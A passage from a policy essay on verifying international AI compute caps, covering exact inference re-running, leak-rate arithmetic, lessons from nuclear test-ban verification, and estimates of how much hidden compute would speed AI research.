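A better solution is to make the runs identical. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates results that match to the last bit without special software that forces calculations into a fixed order. Two AI companies, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, do use such software. DeepSeek, which has published its software for the V4 model, reports little loss of speed, and Thinking Machines reports a loss of about 5%. If honest runs always match, the verifier needs no tolerance and should seek an explanation for every mismatch.

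Exact matching requires much more record-keeping, though. The operator has to log which requests the chips handled together, how it divided the model among them and which version of every program it used. The verifier needs the same type of chip or a faithful simulation of it. An update to any layer of the software can break the match. Keeping every training run and experiment in a research fleet reproducible is also much harder than keeping one model's inference reproducible.

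Checking random computations is probably worth the effort, because a cheat can exploit any tolerance for honest noise. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information per token in the differences that a verifier tolerates. In a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the operator controls all the outputs, but the leak is far larger than any other they found in their design.

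### Secrecy, overhead and untested equipment

Operators may object most strongly to the secured facility, because it has to process model weights, training code and customers' conversations on computers that a rival state has partly supplied. If engineers could limit leaks to one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 100-kilobyte description of a new training method would take only 13 minutes. Cankaya therefore wants stricter isolation for the facility than for the data centre, and notes that even a few leaked bits could matter.

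The hashes carry a smaller risk. A verifier could guess short messages, calculate their hashes and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could crack the hash of any ordinary phrase of fewer than seven tokens in under a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens into each message, or calculating each hash over many messages.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for the facility. These cryptographic methods let an operator prove that it did a computation correctly without showing the data. They are still very slow, and Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Random sampling makes the approach more feasible, because the operator would need to prove only the computations that the verifier picked.

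The other requirements look manageable in theory. Cankaya aims to keep the cost of the whole system below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips running inference at full capacity would produce about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. Storing this on hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, well under 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and compression could greatly reduce that. Re-running can also take little compute if the verifier accepts a tolerance. A model can check a finished text three to five times faster than it can write one, so checking 0.1% of all tokens might take as little as 0.02 to 0.03% of the original compute.

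None of these estimates comes from a full-size system. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration tap in a few months, but specialists would then have to try to break it. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods at a meeting organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), one speaker presented a prototype that overcomes the problem of inexact re-runs, but many of the approaches weren't ready to deploy at scale.

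*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more pessimistic about existing prototypes. It lists three measures, any one of which would probably slow training substantially with today's methods: proof that declared work accounts for over 95% of computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or re-running computations accurately enough that less than 0.01% of the output could carry hidden data. When the essay appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds, but in a later note expected prototypes of some of the measures within months.

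### Where more precision stops helping

Supporters of random checks have to choose how many computations to re-run. One way is to compare how much compute could escape the checks with how much is unmonitored, meaning it is on chips that nobody has declared. No check at a declared site can reach these chips, just as none could reach Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites.

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips. The project estimated how much AI compute China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total, assuming that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

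*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who helped to write the plan, says investigators would locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, so they are hard to hide. Investigators would trace most of the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips. The 1.5% they would miss is close to the pessimistic end of the interval, and the often-quoted 0.1% is the optimistic end.

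The total that a state can hide is then the sum of two leaks:

**hidden compute = (leak rate × declared compute) + unmonitored compute**

The leak rate is a percentage of one state's declared chips, while Plan A's figures are percentages of the world's compute, so they are easier to add as numbers of chips. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and the state declares 2 million of them. Plan A's interval is then 20,000 to 280,000 unmonitored chips.

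| Leak rate at declared sites | Declared chips doing hidden work | Total with 20,000 unmonitored | Total with 280,000 unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 120,000 | 140,000 | 400,000 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 40,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 22,000 | 282,000 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 20,200 | 280,200 |

At the optimistic end, reducing the leak rate from 6% to 1% removes 100,000 of the 140,000 hidden chips. Reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01% removes only 1,800 of 22,000, although the verifier would have to work far more precisely. At the pessimistic end, the reduction from 6% to 1% removes only a quarter of the hidden chips, and further reductions hardly matter.

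For this state, the two leaks are equal at a leak rate of 1% in the optimistic case and 14% in the pessimistic one. A verifier who used the 0.1% from Plan A as the limit for declared sites would be ten times stricter than needed to make the leaks equal, even in the optimistic case. A state with half the world's chips would need a tighter limit, because its leaks would be equal at 0.2% in the optimistic case.

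Adding up chips treats them all as equally useful. Hidden work behind a network tap is less useful if its results can't get out, which is another reason to worry more about secret sites. But an operator might use hidden work at declared sites to support a small secret one. The two together could then be worth more than their sum, so a verifier should probably aim somewhat below the point where the leaks are equal.

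Other estimates of unmonitored compute are closer together than they look. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* assumes that a developer or state might hide about 5% of its compute, and notes that past intelligence counts of weapons such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15%. For a state with 2 million chips, 5% is 100,000, well within Plan A's range, and 15% is 300,000, just above it.

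Smuggling is another reason to doubt the optimistic end. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Even the lower bound slightly exceeds the 280,000 chips at the top of Plan A's range in the example.

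Inspectors could still find many smuggled chips, since many may be in large data centres that China would have to declare. But smuggling undermines the customer records that Plan A would use to find chips outside the large sites. If even a fifth of the median estimate stayed hidden, that would be 132,000 chips, more than six times the optimistic figure. A verifier would then gain more from finding a tenth of those chips than from cutting the leak rate at declared sites from 0.1% to 0.01%.

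## The case that the tolerance is a political decision

None of the approaches described so far can produce a tolerance by calculation alone. Someone has to decide how much hidden research is dangerous, how far a company may exceed its cap, or what chance of missing a false record is acceptable. Supporters of the fourth view think this is unavoidable. A government can use measurements to work out how large a violation it would notice and how often it would miss a smaller one, but it has to decide how much of that doubt to accept.

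Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues from the history of arms control that the tolerance is a political decision. Daley's test case is an agreement in which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size and let a joint secretariat monitor it. The secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories, and the two governments would settle in advance what counts as a significant breach.

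Daley's main claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Records that reassure the verifier may also expose strategically valuable information. If the operator withholds some of them, doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more records. Better AI analysis doesn't solve this, because it helps the verifier find both violations and secrets in the same data. On this view, the parties accept a tolerance partly because closer checking would expose secrets.

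In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also see the tradeoff between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. But they think that special-purpose hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked could make rules on data-centre computations verifiable within a few years, without exposing the operator's secrets. The network tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed is a step in this direction, since it would send the verifier only hashes. More assurance therefore doesn't always require giving up more secrecy, but if a design leaks even a little, somebody still has to decide how much leakage to accept for how much assurance.

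### Three inspections or seven

Daley's main historical example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1958 a conference of experts found that 160 to 170 land stations, ten ships and on-site inspections could detect and identify explosions down to 1–5 kilotons (1,000–5,000 tons of TNT), according to the National Academies. The inspections were necessary because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. A US participant recalled that the Americans would not accept any plan without them (Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, 2016).

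The two sides then bargained over the number of inspections. According to a chronology in TIME, the Americans suggested 20 in August 1960 and the Soviets offered three. In November 1961 the Soviets withdrew the idea, saying the West only wanted to send in spies. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven a year, and the Soviets were again willing to consider two or three.

That March, The Harvard Crimson reported that the official American reason for seven inspections was that the Soviets could otherwise conceal underground tests below five kilotons. The Soviet figure reflected how much access the government would give to foreigners it suspected of spying. Daley concludes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and most of the evidence supports this. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement within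 the Kennedy administration about how many inspections it needed. In April the Americans and British reportedly offered about 30 over seven years, or just over four a year (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). A technical minimum of seven would be unlikely to fall to about four in two months. Science probably had some influence, though, since seismology was improving while the American number fell from 20.

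The sampling formula shows how much the chance of detection differs between three inspections and seven. Suppose that 100 unexplained tremors occurred in a year, that ten of them were secret tests, and that inspectors picked sites at random. Three inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Real inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors and done better. But the formula can't determine whether a 27% chance of exposure is enough to deter a government, or whether raising it to 53% is worth four more visits by possible spies.

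The negotiators of the 1963 test ban never agreed on inspections. On 15 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew his offer to allow them, and the American and British envoys replied that they would accept a ban in three environments without inspections (Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*). The resulting treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, but it also let the signatories keep testing underground. A compute agreement could fail in a similar way if governments can't agree on a tolerance and instead exempt whatever is hardest to check, such as internal inference.

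### A limit of 150 kilotons

The closest precedent for a compute cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Verifiers had to judge compliance from a noisy measurement.

The limit was a compromise within the American government. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could comfortably monitor all three levels. Van der Vink and Paine think the government most likely chose 150 because it would interfere least with American weapons development.

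To estimate the size of a test, or its yield, seismologists measured its waves at stations around the world and converted their magnitude into kilotons. US officials described the result as accurate to within a factor of two. This means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If the errors are random and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the test for missing plutonium also works here:

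| Uncertainty (95% range) | Alarm threshold for 5% false alarms | Smallest test caught 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 268 kt | 422 kt |
| Factor of 1.5 | 211 kt | 275 kt |
| Factor of 1.3 | 187 kt | 222 kt |

The false-alarm rate is for a single compliant test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit. A government that instead objected to every reading above the limit would wrongly accuse the other side after half of such tests.

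The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, compared judging whether a nuclear test exceeded the yield limit to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Police ignore a reading of 58.7 but act above 65. By that standard, a violation would be likely only at a measured yield of about 180 to 190 kilotons. But if the method of measuring yield is accurate only to within a factor of two, that threshold would still flag at least a quarter of compliant tests at the limit.

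The Office of Technology Assessment also argued that random error gives a cheat no real opportunity, because nobody can predict its direction. That is mostly right for a long series of tests. With the alarm at 268 kilotons, a single 200-kiloton test has about an 80% chance of passing, but ten of them have only a 10% chance of all passing. As the office conceded, a state that needed just one or two slightly oversized tests might well take the risk.

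The two governments did agree on one tolerance. Because designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly, the governments would not treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. This understanding, nicknamed the "whoops" clause, covered only mistakes by the country doing the testing, but most of the trouble came from mistakes by the country doing the measuring.

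### The correction behind the charges

The American formula for converting magnitudes into yields came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid, so an explosion of the same size produces a larger signal there. The Americans had seen this effect in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

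Seismologists therefore had to subtract a correction from Soviet magnitudes. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a formula for large explosions in Nevada. With the correction added, it becomes

**log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × (magnitude − correction) − 4.95**

The largest Soviet tests in the years after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. The estimated yield of such a test depends heavily on the correction:

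| Correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kt |
| 0.2 | 355 kt |
| 0.35 | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | 173 kt |

In 1977 the US government adopted 0.2, although Evernden and Marsh say the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4 for the Kazakh site. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the Air Force's scientific panel deliberately chose about half of what the data suggested, to be relatively sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

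Such caution is a legitimate policy, but the panel should not have built it into the conversion formula. If the right correction was 0.4, an honest 150-kiloton test would typically have appeared as 267 kilotons, almost exactly the alarm threshold for a factor-of-two method. About half of honest tests at the limit would then have crossed the threshold, instead of 5%. A government that wants to be strict can openly lower its alarm threshold and accept more false alarms. By putting the strictness in the formula instead, the Americans made a policy choice look like evidence about Soviet behaviour.

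The Carter administration privately protested about apparent violations. From 1981 to 1990, its successors repeatedly and publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, but about as many American tests would too under the same method. It also calculated that if a country carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, a factor-of-two method would have a 92% chance of estimating at least one at 225 kilotons or more.

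The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* also made a reasonable complaint, that the Americans were judging compliance from signals recorded thousands of miles away. But a Defense Department witness overstated the problem when he told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons "may have, with 95 percent probability," a yield as high as 300. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less was about 1 in 40, and the chance of this happening in two such tests was about 1 in 1,600.

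### Adequate and effective verification

US officials had general standards for how much doubt was acceptable, and in the 1970s the standard was "adequate" verification. The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on the treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, defined this as enough verification to protect the substance of the agreement, without having to "detect every nuance" of Soviet conduct. The United States had to be able to notice a secret deployment large enough to matter strategically, and smaller violations if they suggested that the Soviets meant to abandon the treaty.

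The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification, which it presented as stricter, and put more weight on on-site inspection. Supporters of a tougher line argued, for example in the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, that the older approach had failed to deter Soviet violations and had wrongly dismissed them as insignificant. Yet the best-known definition of effective verification, usually associated with Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze, also allows for small violations, since it requires a government to detect only militarily significant ones in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* used much the same test to defend the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. William Colby, a former CIA director, conceded that the Soviets could hide a few of the banned missiles but said it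 was "not possible to hide an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times (1988)).

Both standards are based on the harm a violation could do, as is the IAEA's significant quantity, but neither includes a number. In a 1985 book, the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI treated how much evasion would matter militarily as a political question, and noted that governments argue about it internally as well as with each other.

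The judgement can also change while the instruments stay the same. Van der Vink and Paine say that the Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor of two because they expected to detect sustained cheating, and because a single oversized test that escaped detection would bring little advantage. By 1987 Defense Department officials were arguing that Soviet warheads had become smaller, so a secret test of 300 to 450 kilotons could now be useful. Whether or not the argument was correct, it was a sensible kind of reason for tightening a tolerance, and better algorithms would be a similar reason in a compute regime.

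A worse reason to change a tolerance is that a new instrument has become available. In the 1980s the Reagan administration promoted CORRTEX, which measures how fast the shock wave from an underground nuclear test crushes a cable in a hole beside the bomb. Officials claimed it was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, and 1.3 then became the new standard for acceptable verification. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people thought the government had chosen the standard to fit the system. A regulator who adopted a 6% tolerance for compute only because auditors can achieve it would be making the same mistake, though here the tolerance might be too lax.

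### What calibration changed

Doubts about the correction could be resolved by measuring explosions of known yield at the Soviet site. In a joint experiment in 1988, each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves alone to estimate the yield of the Soviet test of 14 September at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements.

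CORRTEX reportedly put the American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation by the United States. US officials said the true yield was clearly below the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists had measured 140. The American explanation was plausible, since 163 is well within a factor of 1.3 of 140. But the Soviets could have given the same explanation for many of the tests that the United States had called likely violations.

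In February 1990 the US government stopped calling the violations "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. That year the two sides completed a new verification protocol that allowed on-site measurement, and in September the Senate unanimously consented to ratification.

Calibration doesn't explain all of this. Relations between the two countries were improving anyway, and Evernden and Marsh saw the government moving towards a larger correction a year before the experiment. Better evidence didn't always persuade officials either. In June 1988 the head of the arms control agency told Congress that the case for likely violations had become stronger, although several technical reviews had found no basis for it. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real dispute was over whether the United States should keep testing, and that the agencies judging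 verification opposed further limits. Paine also had a side in the dispute, because he worked for an environmental group that ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union to support a test ban.

Even so, the history is evidence against the strongest form of the political view, which holds that governments use the numbers only to justify what they already want. A government that dislikes an agreement can question any measurement, but calibration reduces the uncertainty it can point to. The charge of likely violations depended on a correction that became much harder to defend once both sides had compared measurements of the same explosions.

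Setting the limit at zero wouldn't avoid the problem, because verifiers would have to argue about the smallest events, which they measure worst. The US State Department said in 2022 that some Russian activities since 1996 had not met a "zero-yield" standard for nuclear tests. But according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), the United States does not know how many experiments above that standard, if any, Russia conducted in 2019. A ban on all undeclared research compute would have the same difficulty.

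### Agreeing on the errors first

The original treaty's protocol provided for calibration by requiring the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. The Senate withheld its consent, partly because of doubts about measurement, so the exchange that would have reduced those doubts didn't take place until June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

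Governments that want a compute agreement should therefore calibrate their measurements before any cap applies, whether or not the agreement has been ratified. Each side could run workloads of known size in some of the other's data centres and compare them with the meter readings and logs there. If a verifier built its power model on its own data centres and the model overstated a rival's compute use by 5%, an honest operator with 10,000 chips would appear to have 500 doing undeclared work. With the alarm set at 2% of capacity and a standard error of 1%, as in the first example, it would go off almost every fortnight. More readings wouldn't correct the error, just as they wouldn't for a badly calibrated instrument at a plutonium plant.

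The two sides would also have to write down an error model that includes the formula for converting readings into GPU-hours, the size of its random and systematic errors, and the evidence for each correction. The formula should give the best estimate, and any extra caution should go into the alarm threshold, where both governments can see and bargain over it. They would need a procedure for revising a correction and recalculating old balances, since an error in the formula affects past accusations as well as future ones.

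A compute version of the "whoops" clause should treat an operator's accidental breach of the cap separately from a verifier's measurement error. It should also define "slight" in GPU-hours, which the 1974 understanding never did in kilotons. Each government should run the same test on its own data centres before accusing the other, because the American nuclear programme would have failed the standard that the United States applied to the Soviet Union.

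## How much hidden compute would speed up AI research

Before two governments can agree on how much measurement error to tolerate, they need some idea of how large a breach would matter. For plutonium, the answer depends partly on physics, because a bomb requires a minimum amount of material. AI research probably has no such minimum, since a company with half the compute still makes progress, only more slowly.

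### A curve instead of a critical mass

A simple model makes research speed depend on compute raised to a power g:

**speed = constant × (research compute)^g**

If g is 1, twice the compute gives twice the speed. If g is 0.5, twice the compute gives 1.4 times the speed. When a company may use a share c of its compute for research and secretly uses a further share h, its research speeds up by

**gain = (1 + h/c)^g − 1**

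Under a 15% cap, the gains are:

| g | 1% of all compute hidden | 3% hidden | 6% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 15% | 29% |
| 1 | 7% | 20% | 40% |

The gains rise smoothly with the amount of hidden compute, so the model has no threshold at which that amount becomes significant. The gains also depend on how much compute is hidden relative to the amount permitted for research, so each hidden GPU-hour adds more under a tighter cap. At a company that openly spends 66% of its compute on research, hiding another 3% would speed up research by only about 2% at g = 0.5.

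There could still be a minimum amount of hidden compute needed to speed up some kinds of research. Some ideas need to be tested on a model close in size to a leading one, and a developer with too little hidden compute for one such test could use it only for smaller experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model when AI that improves AI would set off an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, the outcome depends on whether each discovery makes the next one harder, how much work is duplicated when research runs in parallel, and how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. More chips would make the explosion happen sooner but wouldn't determine whether it happens, so the model has no equivalent of a nuclear critical mass. However, it assumes an AI that can already replace human researchers,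 and a hidden project might need some minimum amount of compute to develop one.

### Estimates of the exponent

Recent estimates of g run from about 0.45 to 0.9. At the low end, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so g is 0.45 if labour is held constant. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) suggests that an American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research 1.9 times as fast, which implies a g of 0.51.

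The AI Futures Project's models give higher values of g. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites the group's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, which implies a g of 0.70. A more detailed analysis with the group's model, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, estimates that a tenfold cut in compute makes takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. This implies a g of 0.78, with a range of 0.54 to 0.90.

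The higher figure comes from counting training as well as experiments. In this analysis, an AI's capability is the sum of all the training so far, with each operation weighted by the efficiency of the software at the time. After a tenfold cut, training adds a tenth as much as before, and progress immediately slows by the full factor of ten. Research into better software slows by less than that, so software gradually improves relative to capability and progress partly recovers. If research effort varies with compute to the power e, and b measures how quickly further software improvements become harder to find, the lasting effect works out as

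**g = (e + b) / (1 + b)**

For example, g is 0.75 when e = 0.5 and b = 1. If improvements become harder very quickly, g approaches 1 because progress then comes almost entirely from raw computing power.

The formula assumes that the company cuts experiments, AI researchers and training by the same proportion, but hidden compute might not be split that way. An operator that can hide small experiments but has to declare its big training runs would gain less than the table shows.

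Unlike sigma at a plutonium plant, none of these figures is measured. The AI Futures Project polled AI researchers to get its value for the effect of experiment compute, and most of the uncertainty in its slowdown estimate comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. Agreement between the estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since many of the people making them know each other's work.

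### Whether compute or researchers limit progress

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the mix of compute and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Companies can replace compute with researchers fairly easily if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, each is of little use without the other.

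The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, so researchers can largely make up for missing compute. Counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, on the theory that larger models require larger tests, lowers the estimate to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

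How much hidden compute speeds up research depends strongly on σ. Suppose that g is 0.5 at full speed, and that a company cuts research from 66% of its compute to 15% while keeping all its researchers. Secretly adding another 3% of its compute to research would then raise research compute by 20%. If σ is 2.58, the cut lowers g to about 0.29, and the hidden compute speeds up research by 6%. If σ is 0.5, which implies a milder shortage than the second estimate does, the cut raises g to about 0.81 and the speedup is 16%. If σ is zero, the speedup is the full 20%.

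The data can't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research to training compute for only one company in one year, OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they say the result could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also include operations and product staff.

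In the second version, hidden compute is very valuable, but a runaway explosion on a fixed stock of chips is implausible because the chips would soon limit how many experiments AI researchers could run. In the first version, an explosion is plausible, but a little extra compute does less for a company with plenty of researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes the middle position that a shortage of compute would stop the process only in its late stages.

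The dispute over σ will matter less as AI agents take over research. Larsen and Dean count internal inference as research, so their cap limits the number of both AI researchers and experiments. An operator who hides 20% more compute can then run 20% more of both. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research effort then rises by 20% whatever the value of σ, and only duplication between parallel projects reduces the gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes the same penalty for duplication. A g of 0.45 is therefore probably too low for a heavily automated laboratory, unless duplication is severe.

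Evidence from inside the companies is still thin. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more compute, which also speeds up research. That seems right in principle, but outsiders can't check the size of the correction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

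### How much of the delay a cheat could undo

Larsen and Dean call the one-year delay from their 15% cap a rough estimate. The exponent shows what it implies, though the following is a reconstruction and not their own derivation. Going from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. If an explosion would have taken T years at full speed, it takes 4.4^g × T years under the cap, and

**delay = T × (4.4^g − 1)**

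Setting the delay to one year gives T, and the model can then show how much of the year a company would undo by cheating from the first day:

| g | Slowdown | Length of explosion without a cap | Delay lost if 3% is hidden | Delay lost if 6% is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 times | 10.9 months | 61 days | 108 days |
| 0.78 | 3.2 times | 5.5 months | 71 days | 123 days |
| 0.9 | 3.8 times | 4.3 months | 75 days | 130 days |

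The losses hardly depend on the exponent g. A higher g makes hidden compute more useful, but it also means that the one-year delay comes from a shorter explosion, which leaves less time to use that compute. A regulator who accepts the one-year figure can therefore roughly estimate the losses without resolving the dispute over g.

Hiding 6% of compute, the error that Larsen and Dean think strong auditing could achieve, would take away about a third of the year if the error is a share of all compute. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to study a rule that companies wait 60 days before using a new AI model for their own research. In that model, the rule delayed superintelligence by 126 days, about as much time as the hidden 6% would take away.

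The same calculation can give a value for the significant quantity. If a government is willing to lose one month of the year, it has to detect hidden research that uses about 1.1 to 1.4% of all compute. That is 110 to 140 chips in a fleet of 10,000, and 3,300 to 4,200 in a fleet of 300,000. One month is an arbitrary choice, but officials can debate a month of delay more sensibly than a number of GPU-hours.

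The model leaves out growth in the fleet. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, although it projects that longer construction times will slow this growth. At that rate, a company held to 15% would return to its pre-cap level of research compute after 23 months. A percentage cap therefore slows research most at first, which is why elifland and romeo would rely on deployment lags for the longer term.

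### Why a fixed amount goes out of date

The compute needed for a given AI result keeps falling because developers find better algorithms and data, whereas the critical mass of plutonium stays the same. Seferis and Fist cite a threefold fall each year. At that rate, a limit of 1,000 chips would have to drop to 333 after one year to prevent the same result.

The yearly gain in AI training efficiency is uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates it at about 3.5-fold, partly from comparisons within two families of open models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They attribute a 12-fold gain in efficiency to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or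 1.9-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 530 chips | 280 | 150 |
| 3-fold | 333 chips | 111 | 37 |
| 3.5-fold | 286 chips | 82 | 23 |

Patel and Han's figure may be too low for leading companies. They tested only published methods, and their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 at which the MIRI draft would ban new training. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones.

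Even at the right rate of reduction, a limit revised only once a year becomes too loose between revisions. If that rate is threefold a year, the limit is three times the intended level by the day before each revision. Cutting it by 24% every quarter would keep it no more than a third above the intended level.

Newer data from OpenAI suggest that progress may have sped up, but they don't give a rate for this table. In November the company published the log-perplexity of 13 models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, so lower values mean better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual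 fall in perplexity went from 2% to 14%.

A model can predict text better because its developer used more compute, better algorithms or better data, but only better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a cheat would need. Multiplying the yearly fall in the table by seven would therefore be a mistake. OpenAI would have to publish each model's training compute alongside its perplexity to separate these effects.

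The sudden acceleration may also show OpenAI catching up. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the steep line may soon flatten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, questions the measurements, because the test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code and the company changed how it splits text into tokens from one model to the next. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

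After pretraining, developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A regulator who watched only pretraining would have missed that improvement. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December and considers loss an excellent research tool, but he also warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

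Broader capability indices don't show the same break in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. If so, better pretraining doesn't necessarily improve task performance to the same degree. For now, threefold a year is a reasonable planning figure, but regulators should expect to revise it.

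### A share of compute or a fixed amount

The two units fit different dangers, and over time they drift in opposite directions.

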